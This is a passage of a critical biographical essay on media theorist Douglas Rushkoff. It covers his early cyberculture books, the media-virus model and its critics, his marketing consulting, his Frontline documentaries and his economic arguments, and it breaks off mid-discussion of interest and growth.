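# Douglas Rushkoff: career and ideas, from Cyberia to Team Human

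## Theatre training and the first books on internet culture, 1983 to 1996

Douglas Rushkoff (born 1961) is an American writer, documentary maker and professor of media theory and digital economics at Queens College, part of the City University of New York. He made his name in the early 1990s with enthusiastic books about the people gathering on the early internet, and later became a critic of the companies that took it over. He turned to artificial intelligence late in his career, but in November 2025 Bell and Chaplin (2025), in *Douglas Rushkoff on Being the Intellectual Dominatrix of Billionaire Tech Bros*, called his podcast, Team Human, required listening for AI sceptics. His standing comes from thirty years of writing about how each new medium affects its users and who ends up in charge of it, rather than from building AI systems.

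Media theory is the study of how means of communication shape thought and society, apart from the messages they carry. A media theorist studying television, for example, is less interested in tonight's news than in how getting news from a screen at home changes a country. Media ecology is the school of media theory, linked with Marshall McLuhan and Neil Postman, that treats each medium as an environment people live in. Cyberculture, Rushkoff's first real subject, means the groups and ideas that grew up around personal computers and online networks in the late 1980s and 1990s.

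### From directing to media

At nineteen, Rushkoff was a premedical student who, by his own account, felt trapped in a plan to become a doctor, and he gave it up for the theatre. He graduated magna cum laude from Princeton University in 1983, having studied English and theatre, then moved to Los Angeles and took a master's degree in directing at the California Institute of the Arts. He next held a postgraduate fellowship at the American Film Institute. According to his biography on the podcast Hidden Forces, he also received a director's grant from the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences and worked as a tutor and a certified stage fight choreographer.

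Rushkoff has only partly explained how he went from directing theatre to writing about media. In an interview, *Bio-Media Theory* (2005), he recalled that the play itself had interested him less than the proscenium arch (the frame that separates the stage from the audience) and the ritual going on in the room. He said that he took psychedelic drugs after deciding to leave medicine, and that they helped him see that people put frames around events everywhere. The idea extends easily to television, where somebody also chooses the frame. His theatre training also shows in his early writing. In *Media* (1994), a magazine excerpt from his book *Media Virus*, he argued that irony was protecting viewers from propaganda, and he supported this by citing the playwright Bertolt Brecht, who broke the illusion on stage to give audiences room to think.

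### Cyberia

Rushkoff's first book, *Free Rides* (1991), was a guide to altering consciousness without drugs. *Cyberia* followed, though it was almost never published, if his recollection is right. According to Bell and Chaplin, he signed the contract in 1992 and the publisher cancelled the book the next year because it expected that by publication "the Internet was going to be over". In a 2009 interview he named the publisher as Bantam and dated the cancellation to 1992. In *The Media Virus, My Problem Child* (2018) he gave 1992 as the year of the planned release. These dates cannot all be right, and every version comes from Rushkoff rather than Bantam. Some delay is plausible, since in his preface to the 1994 paperback he said he had written the book a year or so earlier.

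*Cyberia* (1994) describes a subculture centred on San Francisco. Rushkoff writes that a teenager handed him a flyer for an illegal rave, an all-night party with electronic music and psychedelics, and that after a few months among the people he met there he "started believing them". They included hackers, programmers, mathematicians and neopagans. Some were already famous, such as Timothy Leary, the psychologist who had promoted LSD in the 1960s, and John Perry Barlow, who wrote lyrics for the Grateful Dead and co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online.

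The first chapter opens with the story of Craig Neidorf. At seven, he found a hidden room in a video game, with a message from the game's creator inside, and went looking for more. By his teens he was editing *Phrack*, an online magazine for hackers. Prosecutors charged him with publishing a telephone company document about the emergency 911 system, which they valued at $79,000. At the trial, a company employee revealed that customers could buy the same information for less than $30. Rushkoff concluded that Neidorf and his friends were exploring, and that adults had mistaken their curiosity for theft.

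Cyberia links hackers with dancers on LSD because both, in Rushkoff's account, move freely through the same boundless territory. Hypertext lets a reader jump from a portrait to the sitter's family tree to immigration policy in any order, and a network lets people meet regardless of distance. Ravers told him that they reached the same territory without a computer, through drugs, dancing, ritual and chaos mathematics. Chaos theory studies systems in which a tiny change in one place can have enormous effects elsewhere. Its practitioners used computers to draw fractals, shapes whose patterns recur at smaller and smaller scales, and the pictures looked very like what people saw on LSD. On this view, mathematicians and LSD users had both glimpsed how the world is really put together, and the ordinary, linear picture of reality was a habit that people could exchange for another. Rushkoff called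 the shared territory Cyberia, and described it as the place a businessman goes during a telephone call and a shaman goes when he leaves his body.

This argument is weak. The resemblance between fractals and hallucinations may be a fact about fractals or about eyesight, but it is no reason to think that reality is "up for grabs", as Rushkoff reports the dancers concluding. His account of the physics is worse. He describes quantum physicists as discovering that reality conforms to their expectations. They actually discovered that measurement plays a peculiar role in the theory, and experimental results still often contradict what they expect. The book is much better as a record of what a group of clever and hopeful people believed.

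Their largest prediction was that humanity would soon leap out of history into a timeless dimension, with the computer network as the wiring of a global brain and human beings as its neurons. Rushkoff mostly attributes this prediction to the people he met. His own predictions were more modest. He expected the style, inventions and attitudes of the cyberians to become as hard to ignore as the cash machine and MTV, and viewers with home-made media to learn to take apart the images intended to persuade them. The first of his own predictions came true within a few years, but the leap out of history did not happen. His 1994 preface already conceded that many of the most optimistic forecasts were "very far from being realized".

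R.U. Sirius, the founding editor of the cyberculture magazine *Mondo 2000* and one of the subjects of *Cyberia*, liked the book. His back-cover blurb, which Erowid transcribes, calls it colourful, funny and "sometimes embarrassing". Publishers Weekly called it a "heady report". Mark Dery was less favourable in *Escape Velocity*, a critical history of the same world from Grove Atlantic. He called *Cyberia* a "cyber-hippie travelogue" and saw New Age mysticism and a good deal of apolitical self-absorption in the movement. Rushkoff's website, on its page for *Life in the Trenches of Hyperspace* (the book's subtitle), describes him as a participant observer and not a journalist. The description is fair and explains both his access to the scene and his credulity about it.

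### Media Virus

The introduction to *Cyberia* mentions activists who launch media "viruses", and Rushkoff devoted another book, *Media Virus! Hidden Agendas in Popular Culture*, to the idea. It was published in 1994, though some sources say 1995. The magazine excerpt of June 1994 announced publication for that October, Elon University's archive of predictions lists the book under 1994, and Penguin Random House dates the paperback to February 1996.

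Rushkoff starts from the "datasphere", his word for the network of cable television, talk radio, fax machines, camcorders and computer bulletin boards. He complained that older critics treated media as channels that carry news of real events. For people who grew up with television, he argued, the datasphere was itself a place, "our new natural environment", where they spent their time and formed their friendships. This is media ecology in all but name, but without its pessimism. McLuhan had held that every extension of the body is also a kind of amputation, and Rushkoff thought he was wrong. "We've been empowered, folks," he wrote, arguing that the wires that brought television into the home could also carry messages out.

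A media virus is what travels through this environment. It works in four steps.

1. Something catches the public's attention. This is the shell, which Rushkoff compares to the protein coat of a biological virus. It may be an event, a song, a scientific theory, a sex scandal or a pop star.
2. The shell sticks wherever people notice it, and the media repeat it. Talk shows discuss the news report, comedians parody the talk shows, and each repetition supplies material for the next.
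3. Less obvious ideas travel inside. Rushkoff calls them memes, the word that the biologist Richard Dawkins coined in 1976 for units of culture that pass from mind to mind as genes pass from body to body.
4. The memes take hold where the culture is confused. If a society has never settled what it thinks about race, drugs or free speech, the new ideas meet little resistance.

The shell and the memes therefore succeed for different reasons. A provocative image spreads quickly, but its lasting effect depends on the host. A 2005 blog post, *contagious media the bzz and the law*, quotes Rushkoff as saying that our fascination is a sign that we are not "immune".

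Viruses also differ in how they start. Some are deliberate, like the one Sirius was planning called Mondo Vanilli, a rock group meant to test how far a band could get with no product and no performances. Others begin by accident and are then adopted by people who find them useful. When the quarrel between Woody Allen and Mia Farrow became news in August 1992, during the presidential campaign, Republicans, who had been denouncing New York as decadent, worked Allen into the introductions to President Bush's speeches. Still others spread without being planned or adopted, because they touch on something people are already sensitive about. Opponents can also spread a virus. Rushkoff observes that Ice-T's song "Cop Killer" owed its fame to the people trying to suppress it.

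Rushkoff's favourite case is the Rodney King videotape. In March 1991 a bystander with a camcorder filmed Los Angeles police officers beating King, a Black motorist. Rushkoff writes that the beating was on millions of televisions within hours, on talk shows within days and in the courtroom drama *L.A. Law* within weeks. A video game, a comic book and trading cards followed within the year. In 2005 he explained that the tape was the shell. White policemen beat Black men "all the time", he argued, but this time somebody had caught them on a home camera, and media pass on stories about media more readily than anything else. Inside the shell were questions about racism, police violence, Los Angeles politics and the power of consumer electronics. In his account, these questions spread because Americans had no settled answers to them, eventually leading to riots in a dozen cities, which gave the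 talk shows more to discuss.

But this account doesn't explain why the riots came so long after the tape. They began at the end of April 1992, on the day a jury failed to convict any of the officers, when Americans had known the tape for more than a year. Rushkoff noticed that analysts had gone over it until it seemed to prove both guilt and innocence, so its meaning can hardly have been in the shell from the start. His model does explain why so many people cared about the verdict. They had watched the evidence at home and felt able to judge it.

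A deeper problem with step four is that Rushkoff offers no way to find a culture's weak spots before a virus has found them. He can only infer afterwards that the culture was confused if an image spread, or that it was immune, or perhaps the shell was dull, if the image didn't. In his 2018 essay he tightened the claim, arguing that a meme can go viral only by touching something repressed, and said a 2005 hamburger commercial starring Paris Hilton failed because it lacked such content. But he grants in the same passage that people share pictures of cute cats with their friends, and these don't obviously touch anything repressed.

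The New York Times found the book "wildly uneven", with "overly optimistic assertions", but granted that Rushkoff had made a spirited case. The reviewer listed among his examples the Willie Horton advertisements of 1988, which featured a Black murderer who had committed rape while on furlough from a Massachusetts prison. They were meant to frighten voters away from Michael Dukakis, the state's governor and the Democratic candidate for president. This example conflicts with Rushkoff's test for telling a virus from a public relations ploy, which was that public relations makes an issue simple and emotional, whereas a virus makes it "dauntingly complex". The Horton advertisements were simple and emotional, yet they spread for the reasons his model gives. Nothing in the mechanism favours rebels over the powerful. The book's optimism depended on assuming that rebels would be the ones to use it,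 but marketers were quicker to do so.

### The objection from Henry Jenkins

In *If It Doesn't Spread, It's Dead (Part One)*, Jenkins, Li and colleagues (2009) objected to describing ideas as viruses because the metaphor reduces people to hosts. Henry Jenkins, a scholar of fans and popular culture, and his colleagues wrote the paper for a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with money from advertisers and broadcasters. They argued that talk of infection portrays audiences as passive and lets producers imagine that they can build a message that spreads by itself. Ideas spread only when people pass them on, and people usually change them in the process.

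Their best example is the LOLcat, a picture of a cat with an ungrammatical caption. Users moved on to walruses and dogs, then to philosophy and a translation of the Bible. The format for making jokes survived these changes, and it is hard to find in it a hidden message that influences people without their noticing. "Crank Dat", the 2007 song by Soulja Boy, spread in a similar way. Football teams, ballet dancers and MIT graduate students each performed it, and people added their own steps, as they always have with dance crazes. In *If It Doesn't Spread, It's Dead (Part Two)*, Jenkins and colleagues proposed replacing "viral" with "spreadable". People share what means something in their own circle, and add to its value by remaking it. Jenkins later developed the idea into a book, and *Defining spreadability* (Jenkins, Ford and Green, 2013) is an extract from it.

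Some of Jenkins and colleagues' criticism does not apply to Rushkoff. The hidden agendas they mean are brand messages, such as those in videos of Mentos exploding out of soda bottles. Rushkoff's were political, and his audiences talk back with their telephones and remote controls. Publishers Weekly's review of *Media Virus!* read the whole book as a claim that viruses empower audiences. But in the 1994 excerpt, Rushkoff also wrote that an exciting idea will probably duplicate itself "without any further effort on the part of the individual", which is plainly the view that Jenkins and colleagues were attacking. He wanted the audience to be both the author of its culture and the tissue that the virus infects, but he did not explain how it could be both.

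Rushkoff gave the *Bio-Media Theory* interview four years before the objection appeared, but it partly answers the complaint about exact copying. He allows that viruses change as they travel, since his own had "mutated" into viral marketing. He also says that the outcome depends largely on the host, and that a meme settles only where a culture has gaps, conflicts or contradictions. This doesn't address the complaint about choice, because people don't decide what contradictions their culture has.

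Later he stopped resisting the point. Memes "do infect us from the outside", he told his old subject R.U. Sirius, who records the remark in *Memes Are For Tricksters*, and the 2018 essay faults viral media for bypassing thought. The essay also observes that outraged opponents repost the most racist memes more often than supporters do, which neither side had made much of before. These opponents choose to share and have reasons for it, as Jenkins and colleagues would insist, but they still spread the thing they hate. "Spreadable" is the better word for memes about cats and dances, though the virus metaphor still partly fits outrage.

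Jenkins and colleagues say Rushkoff "may not have invented" the term "viral media", and the evidence doesn't support a much firmer conclusion. He can fairly claim "media virus" as a phrase with a worked-out model behind it. Admirers also credit him with "datasphere", but that word appeared in Dan Simmons's 1989 novel *Hyperion*.

### Playing the Future

*Cyberia* opens with a remark by Barlow about the terror of "feeling like an immigrant in a place where your children are natives". *Playing the Future* (1996) in effect expands that remark into a book. Rushkoff argued that interactive media were preparing young people, whom he called screenagers, to handle the volume of information that was overwhelming their parents. The book appeared in Britain in 1997 as *Children of Chaos*.

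Rushkoff had set out most of the reasoning in 1994. Children who grow up with a language speak it better than adults who study its rules, and he thought the same held for media. Video games mattered because players could change what was on the screen. Leary, whom Rushkoff quotes with approval, ranked Nintendo with the printing press because children playing downstairs were learning that they could control a screen, while their parents upstairs watched whatever came on. Even solitary play, on this view, trained children for the time when computers would connect them to one another. In 2005 Rushkoff acknowledged shorter attention, weaker memory and less reading, but set against them a gift for recognising patterns. He pointed out that writing had also weakened memory, and that few people would now give it up.

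None of this tests whether such children cope better, and the comparison with language can also be used against Rushkoff's argument. A child who is quick with a controller may not know who wrote the game or what its makers want from him, just as a native speaker may be fluent without knowing any grammar. His boldest claim, that children understood computers and programming languages better than the men who had designed them, was false. He had good reason to say that the young were less afraid of the machines and would get more practice. When he described these books to Edge, an online magazine of ideas, the interviewer replied that the kids had all turned out to be filing to sell shares in their companies, and Rushkoff agreed that he had learned as much.

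Rushkoff is usually credited with coining "screenagers", which is plausible because the word is central to the book. He helped popularise the idea behind "digital native" but did not coin the term. The image of natives and immigrants in *Cyberia* comes from a quotation from Barlow, and the phrase became common through the education writer Marc Prensky's 2001 essay "Digital Natives, Digital Immigrants". Rushkoff did not coin "social currency" either. It was an ordinary English expression for what gains a person acceptance in company, and he narrowed it to mean content, such as a joke or a scandal, that gives people a reason to talk to one another. Although the term's origin is disputed, the idea is a good one and surprisingly close to Jenkins's. It explains that people pass a joke along because they want the conversation, without comparing them to people catching a virus.

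## Marketing, the PBS documentaries and teaching at New York University

Advertisers quickly saw the value of a writer who could explain what young people pass on to one another. In October 1996 a magazine interview, *Tech-tube children* (1996), presented Rushkoff as a leading technology consultant who could help readers get along with screenagers. The next month the New York Times reported that he was selling youth culture's secrets to media companies for more than $7,500 an hour. Friends and readers wrote to complain, and alternative newspapers that had supported him called him a sellout. Rushkoff tells this story critically of himself in *Coercion* (1999), the book in which he came out against the persuasion business, though he insists that his fees never reached the reported figure.

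Rushkoff told Sony to design a games console on which children could make their own games, and the cable company TCI to let viewers broadcast their own news. He told telephone companies to stop treating customers who paid late like criminals. He saw no harm in charging for these ideas, since they were empowering. Howard Rheingold, who wrote about virtual communities, and Mitch Kapor, chairman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, warned him that enthusiasm was blinding him to real threats, but Rushkoff wrote at the time that "vigilance is a dangerous thing."

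### Viral marketing

In the summer of 1997 the American Association of Advertising Agencies invited Rushkoff to talk about *Media Virus* at a convention near Miami. The audience were account planners, who study consumers for agencies, and the organisers had named the event "Mutant Media/Mutant Ideas" after his book. He went to tell the planners that their power was fading, but found that they had read the book as a manual.

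Rushkoff says that before he had put on his name tag, a young executive congratulated him on Calvin Klein's 1995 jeans campaign, which showed teenagers in what looked like an audition for a pornographic film. Protests had put the advertisements on the evening news and given the company more airtime than it could have bought. Rushkoff had never met anyone from Calvin Klein, but the executive wouldn't believe him.

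The campaign fits his model uncomfortably well. The scandal was the shell, and protesters and newsreaders spread it along with the jeans brand inside. Viral marketing, as businesses came to call the practice in the late 1990s, could work without a hidden agenda or a confused culture. Its standard example was Hotmail, a free email service that added a line advertising itself to the end of every message, so people promoted it whenever they wrote to a friend. Hotmail's founders hardly needed Rushkoff's book, and he can claim more influence on advertisers' vocabulary than on their methods. He writes that *Media Virus* had become a standard text in public relations and that advertising schools taught it, but he is the only source for this.

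By 2001 Rushkoff had found a flaw in the idea. In the PBS Frontline interview *Douglas Rushkoff*, he said that if the loudest and strangest things get attention, everyone will compete to be the loudest and strangest. He thought the person sitting quietly and thinking would eventually stand out, and people would turn to media that gave them time to reflect.

### Why he changed his mind

Rushkoff gave his fullest explanation in *Cyber Reconsidered* (2002), a conversation with R.U. Sirius, who had known him since *Cyberia*. He and his friends had seen government as the internet's enemy and believed they had wrested the network from it. They had not realised that keeping government out would let corporations do as they liked. He compared the mistake to taking antibiotics, which kill bacteria but leave excellent conditions for fungus, in this case the corporations.

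Sirius reminded Rushkoff that on a film festival panel in the 1990s he had favored "pedal to the metal", meaning technological change at full speed. Rushkoff replied that he had a theory behind this. The old media ran in one direction, from a few owners to everyone else, and he thought each new camera, fax machine and internet connection made the flow more turbulent, in the physicist's sense. With enough turbulence, nobody at the top could control it, so he favored speed over caution, which would only give the owners time to regroup.

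In Rushkoff's account, they regrouped anyway. A misinformed *Time* cover story about online pornography frightened people away. When people did go online, they used AOL, a commercial service that for a long time did not offer the web. By the time they reached the web, online shops had opened. Full speed had turned out to mean letting "free market libertarians run wild". Rushkoff compared himself to someone who backs the French Revolution until the beheadings start. He remained enthusiastic about technology but admitted the market was much more powerful than he had imagined.

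The antibiotic comparison exaggerates what the activists did. The American government had paid for the network's backbone, and one of its agencies, the National Science Foundation, retired it in 1995 and left the traffic to commercial carriers. Rushkoff says in the same conversation that the network was "officially opened to business" in 1994, which sounds like policy rather than defeat. The activists' great victory was over censorship, when the Supreme Court struck down the main provisions of the Communications Decency Act in 1997. That ruling left Congress free to protect privacy and break up monopolies. The comparison better describes a mood in which the people most likely to demand rules for online business were busy fighting the government, the only body that could make those rules.

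Rushkoff often describes two business events as turning points. The first came in August 1995, when Netscape, which made the leading web browser, went public. In *Cyber Reconsidered* he places the internet's major innovations before that date and credits them to people who gave their software away. Netscape's own history supports his account, because several of its programmers had written an earlier browser, Mosaic, at the University of Illinois. But he also praises two later inventions that programmers at companies wrote, the publishing tool Blogger and the file-sharing program Gnutella. AOL owned the company behind Gnutella.

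The second event came in January 2000, when AOL agreed to use its own shares to buy Time Warner, which owned film studios, magazines and cable channels. Rushkoff calls the $300 billion deal "a merger in name only" in a summary line in *Articles*, the index to his journalism. The purchase illustrates his view that the boom was a pyramid scheme, because AOL exchanged shares at a speculative price for a business with real earnings. Within three years, the combined company had written off most of the deal's supposed value.

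Rushkoff signed the Technorealism statement of March 1998, a short set of principles by writers tired of choosing between utopians and doomsayers. It held that the internet was revolutionary but not utopian, and that government had an important role in it. The point about government reversed Rushkoff's earlier position. A year later, he presented a panel at the South by Southwest festival in Austin. The Austin Chronicle's *Why We Listen to What They Say* (1999) gives its title as "How the Free Market Enslaved the Net".

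Rushkoff has given different dates for his conversion. *Coercion* sets it in the hotel ballroom in 1997, but in *The Thing That I Call Doug* (1999), his interview with the magazine Edge, he said he had wanted to let technology rip until about 1996. He was attacking *Wired*, the magazine of the internet boom, at about the time its British edition closed in early 1997. He told Spike Magazine that *Wired* was a front for right-wing libertarians and complained that the consultants around it charged $10,000 to $15,000 an hour. His opinions had probably been shifting for a year or more before he walked into the ballroom.

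In 2002, Rushkoff did not foresee how soon the corporations would recover. As dot-com companies failed, he told Sirius that the internet had thrown off the fungus and was stronger than ever. He also reprinted an essay arguing that business might as well be left to build the network, since it would never make money there in the long run. Google had made its first annual profit in 2001, from advertising matched to what each user typed. Rushkoff had described a very similar business two years before that, in *Coercion*.

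### Coercion

"I really believed the Internet could put an end to coercion," Rushkoff writes at the start of the book's chapter on online marketing. After the convention, he spent two years as what he calls a double agent, attending advertisers' meetings and reporting on their tactics. His website's page for the book, *Why We Listen to What "They" Say*, lists car salesmen, television preachers, political consultants and cult recruiters among the people he studied.

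He concluded that their tools had changed but their principles hadn't, and in the Edge interview he reduced most of these to two.

The first is regression and transference, terms Rushkoff takes from psychotherapy. If someone can make you feel confused or helpless, you will look for a parent and tend to obey whoever offers to play the part. Car salesmen use the same response that therapists use to help patients. The second is pacing and leading, which he traces to the hypnotist Milton Erickson. The persuader copies your posture, breathing and way of speaking until you are in step, then changes his own, and you follow. Marketers do the same to whole populations by using research to find out what a group already feels, reflecting it in an advertisement, and then steering the group.

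A website can do this to one person at a time, without a salesman. It records which pages a visitor opened, in what order, and whether he bought when the background was red or blue and the offer was on the left or the right. Then it adjusts its pages to suit him. Rushkoff argues that the visitor feels he is acting freely throughout, while nobody at the company has to think about him.

This was a good forecast for 1999, as online shops now routinely test colours and layouts on their customers. The psychology is shakier, since Rushkoff takes pacing and leading from neurolinguistic programming, a system of persuasion for which researchers have found little support. But his forecast doesn't depend on it, because a company can try every layout and keep whichever sells most without knowing why it sells.

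The Media Ecology Association gave *Coercion* its Marshall McLuhan Award in 2002. Publishers Weekly found the book's critique scathing but noted that Neil Postman and others had already covered the subject. Rushkoff admits he once dismissed Postman as a naysayer.

Pat Kane was much harder on Rushkoff in his review, *The double agent who fled Cyberia just in time* (2000). He argued that companies may try everything from hypnotism to conceptual art without any guarantee that it will work. He found the picture of enslaved consumers just as dumb as Rushkoff's earlier belief that faster communication meant revolution. He also doubted Rushkoff's repentance. Rushkoff had told Edge that he had helped an airline develop an application for the Palm Pilot, an early pocket computer, and that such sponsored tools would replace advertisements. Kane asked whether this too was coercion, and whether Rushkoff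 was still being paid for it.

Rushkoff's own accounts of his consulting make "double agent" a flattering name for his first few years in the work. He told Edge that he had begun consulting as research for *Coercion*, got carried away by the income, and stopped "cold turkey" a few months before, in 1999. But according to the book, he was advising companies before he had thought of writing it. Around 2005 he was still advertising himself as a regular consultant to Sony, TCI and advertising agencies, though the list may have been old, since TCI had ceased to exist as a separate company by then. None of this makes his account of the industry false, and some of that account depends on access that only a consultant would have had.

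### The Frontline documentaries

Rushkoff took the argument to a larger audience through Frontline, PBS's documentary series. In *The Merchants of Cool* (2001), he asks what happens to teenagers and the culture when five media companies compete for teenagers' money. American teenagers were then spending more than $100 billion a year and talking their parents into spending another $50 billion. Rushkoff was the film's correspondent and consulting producer. The library record of Goodman, Goodman and Rushkoff's *The merchants of cool* credits the script to Rachel Dretzin, though biographies such as the one at Edge say that he wrote and hosted the film.

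Its best example is a party at the Roseland Ballroom in New York, which Sprite hired to launch a website. Sprite paid teenagers $50 each to fill the room and look cool, and rap stars performed under its logo. MTV filmed the party from overhead and used the footage in a programme that Sprite sponsored. Sprite got credibility, the musicians got publicity and MTV got a cheap show.

Rushkoff uses scenes like this to describe a feedback loop that begins with research. A company called Look-Look sends young "correspondents" to find and photograph trendsetting teenagers, and charges each corporate subscriber $20,000 to see the results. An MTV researcher visits John, an ordinary boy in New Jersey, asks about his clothes and his girlfriend, and edits the tape in MTV style to show to colleagues. Producers then create characters meant to appeal to such viewers. Rushkoff calls the male version the mook,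 a loud, crude boy like the daredevils of *Jackass*, and the female version the midriff, who offers her sexuality as a kind of power, as Britney Spears did. Teenagers watch and imitate these characters, and companies return to film and study the imitation.

Rushkoff says the idea struck him when Barbara, a thirteen-year-old at a modelling convention, noticed his own film crew and began to dance for it. He also shows high-school students on holiday in Florida behaving as if they were on MTV's spring break programmes.

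The loop doesn't fully explain the mook. John wears khakis and sweaters and owns suits for church, and Rushkoff says plainly that he is no mook. If MTV were selling teenagers an image of themselves, it would have put someone like John on television. In the film, the media scholar Robert McChesney explains that viewers with remote controls give a channel very little time, so producers choose whatever gets an instant reaction. The loop therefore exaggerates some traits of teenagers and leaves out others, rather than reflecting them accurately. On this reading, the research helps to sell the mook, but the character didn't originate in its findings.

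The film concludes that teenage rebellion has become another product. Fans of Insane Clown Posse, a Detroit band with deliberately offensive lyrics, believe they have something the mall can't sell, but by the end of the film the band has a major-label deal and a hit album.

John Koch of the Boston Globe made the most serious criticism, in a review collected on the website for Frontline's *The Merchants of Cool*. He complained that a film on the side of young people ignored them as sources of ideas and showed them mainly as pawns. This is a little unfair, since the band's fans explain themselves at some length, but it identifies the argument's weakest point. Whether the loop works depends on what teenagers make of what they watch, and Rushkoff seldom asks them. One boy who does speak, in a Sprite focus group, sees through an advertisement in which a paid basketball star tells viewers not to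 trust paid stars. Newsday's Kevin McDonough added that little of what the film described was new, since the Three Stooges were mooks and Annette Funicello had gone from child star to pin-up decades before Spears.

*The Persuaders* (2004), which Rushkoff wrote with Barak Goodman, widens the subject from teenagers to everyone. Rushkoff, again the correspondent, asks where the advertising arms race will lead, given that every attempt to stand out from the clutter adds to it. He says he has "even worked in" the industry.

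His main case is Song, a low-cost airline that Delta was launching for women. Its marketers invented a typical customer, Carrie, who had three children and shopped at Target. They spent almost a third of a $12 million marketing budget on commercials that showed no aeroplanes, passengers or fares. The film argues that such brands offer the sense of belonging that people once found in churches and schools. Naomi Klein, the author of *No Logo*, replies that a laptop or a pair of running shoes can't provide it, so the customer has to go shopping again. The second half shows the same techniques in politics through the Republican strategist Frank Luntz, who tests words on focus groups. Frontline's *persuading the consumer and the citizen* gives the film's conclusion, that methods for selling goods are spilling over into the "marketplace of ideas". Kane could also have cited Song as evidence, since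 Delta closed it in 2006.

Rushkoff co-wrote *Digital Nation* (2010), which Dretzin directed, and was its correspondent. The film is about how constant connection affects people's minds and relationships. It includes a visit to the Stanford laboratory of Clifford Nass, who tested students who were proud of their ability to multitask. The heaviest multitaskers were more easily distracted than the others and slower at switching between tasks. This finding casts doubt on Rushkoff's expectation in *Playing the Future* that screenagers would thrive on the overload. The film leaves its larger question open, and Rushkoff returned to it in his book *Program or Be Programmed*, which Hidden Forces calls a follow-up.

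By the time of *Generation Like* (2014), Rushkoff was producer, writer and correspondent, according to The Kojo Nnamdi Show (2014). He asks whether social media give teenagers power or are only a new form of marketing. This time he talked to teenagers across the country, Roe (2014) reports, which partly answers Koch. One of them spends hours liking and sharing posts about *The Hunger Games* to climb a ranking of fans on the official website. Rushkoff comments that what looks like grassroots excitement is "a meticulously planned marketing strategy".

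The loop has become much cheaper. In 2001 a researcher had to pay five boys $125 each to say what was popular. Now teenagers publish this information themselves and also do the advertising, for attention or the chance of a prize. When Rushkoff asks some of them what "selling out" means, they think of a concert with no tickets left. He concludes that teenagers hardly see a conflict between expressing themselves and selling things.

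### The Interactive Telecommunications Program

Rushkoff told Edge in 1999 that he had given up consulting to teach at New York University and was much happier. He taught in the Interactive Telecommunications Program, a graduate course at the Tisch School of the Arts where artists and programmers build things with new media. Edge and Frontline both called him a professor of media culture there, but he seems to have taught part-time. He was still teaching there in the autumn of 2008, when he wrote on Boing Boing (2008) that he was teaching "just one course" that semester. Over the years his classes covered media theory and the subversion of media, and he created the Narrative Lab, the course he taught that autumn.

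Students in the Narrative Lab studied how the elements of a story change when the audience can influence it. They looked at Greek drama, the happenings of the 1960s, games and the holodeck, the simulated world in *Star Trek*, and did their own experiments with anything from satellite positioning to fantasy role-playing. Rushkoff wanted them to question the sense of inevitability in traditional stories, or at least in commercially successful ones.

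Rushkoff told Sirius he thought the dot-com boom had been a story imposed on the internet by people who wanted everyone to see it as a business opportunity. He had nothing against stories "as long as we are all allowed to write them". A remote control lets viewers take a story apart, a joystick shows them that they can move the image on the screen, and a keyboard lets them tell stories of their own.

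## Money as a medium, the doctorate and Queens College

By the early 2000s Rushkoff wanted everyone to be allowed to write the rules as well as the stories. He told Peggy Nelson, in her interview *Douglas Rushkoff* (2011), that religion and money attracted him because people refused to think of them as open source, like software whose code anyone may read and change. He dealt with religion in *Nothing Sacred* (2003), which treats Judaism as a tradition open to revision, but money took him much longer.

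Rushkoff (2022), in *Corporations are Software, and Up for Revision*, traces his interest in money as a medium to a call from the New York Times asking for an opinion piece on AOL's purchase of Time Warner. He knew nothing about shares, so he looked at the deal as a media theorist. AOL's subscriptions were levelling off, and he concluded that the company was cashing in its shares because the dot-com boom was nearly over. The newspaper turned the piece down, and the boom ended within months. His chronology is unreliable in places. He dates the call to 1999, before the companies had announced the deal. He also remembers taking a doctorate and then writing a book about the economy, but *Life Inc.* came out in 2009 and the doctorate followed in 2012.

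### Life Inc. and the dissertation

Rushkoff was already working on a book about money when he was mugged in Park Slope, the Brooklyn neighbourhood where he lived. In *Douglas Rushkoff, Life Inc* (Lebkowsky and Rushkoff, 2009), an online discussion with readers, he recalled posting a warning to a mailing list for local parents. The first two replies came from neighbours angry that he had said where it happened, because this might lower the value of their houses. He decided that they had begun to think about their own street the way a corporation thinks about its assets, and he changed the book to explain how people come to think this way.

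His explanation applies media ecology to law and finance. Every medium makes some kinds of behaviour easier than others, which Rushkoff calls its bias. He treats the corporation as software and the currency as the operating system it runs on, each with a bias that somebody built in. Kings granted merchants charters, each a monopoly on trade in some region or product, in return for a share of the profits. Without competitors, a merchant had less reason to improve his goods than to extract more from his territory, and people who had traded for themselves became his employees. Kings also replaced local money with their own coins, which people had to borrow at interest. This money rewards holding it over spending it, and favours large companies, which can borrow more cheaply than small ones. In the resulting social order, which Rushkoff calls corporatism, laws, money and habits of thought are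 arranged around corporations, and people have forgotten that anyone made the rules.

In a published conversation with Lasky and Andersen, Rushkoff insisted that he was not railing against corporations, only explaining how people had come to mistake an invention for a law of nature. The financial crash came when he was halfway through writing the book, and he felt free to spend more of it on alternatives.

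Rushkoff is right that charters and currencies are human inventions, and asking whom they favour is sensible. But he also insists that specific people designed the system for specific reasons, and here his history is often careless. He presents the charter of the Dutch East India Company as a pact between a monarch and his favourite merchants, although the Dutch Republic, which granted it in 1602, had no monarch. He says that American colonists had to hand over their cotton to the British East India Company and could not make mittens from it. In fact, the company's monopoly covered trade with Asia, and it sold the colonists mainly tea.

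The dissertation, *Monopoly Moneys* (2012), makes the same argument in academic form. Utrecht University awarded the degree on 25 June 2012. Frank Kessler was the main supervisor, with Joost Raessens and Mirko Schaefer. Hidden Forces gives the field as New Media and Digital Culture, which suits a thesis mostly about how people came to see corporatism as part of the human condition. *Dissertation Rushkoff* (Grootveld, 2012), the announcement of the defence, summarises the way out that the thesis title promises to "the player". Print and broadcasting sent messages from the top down, and people used to such closed media found a closed economic system natural. People who grow up with interactive media expect to be able to change what is in front of them, so they may come to see the economy as a game whose rules they can rewrite. Rushkoff calls this quality "playability", and his examples include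 peer-to-peer exchange and new currencies. He is applying his earlier hope for the joystick to central banking. However, people cannot change the currency in which they owe rent without anyone else's permission, as a player usually can with a game.

### Does interest force an economy to grow?

Rushkoff's largest economic claim is that money "lent into existence" at interest forces the economy to grow. Banks do create most modern money by lending. When a bank approves a loan it credits the borrower's account, and that deposit is new money. Suppose a bank lends a baker 100 units for a year at 5 percent, and no other money exists. At the end of the year the baker owes 105, but there are only 100 units in the world. The missing 5 must come from another loan, and that loan carries interest too. If borrowers always cover their interest by borrowing more, the total debt after *n* years is

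100 × 1.05ⁿ
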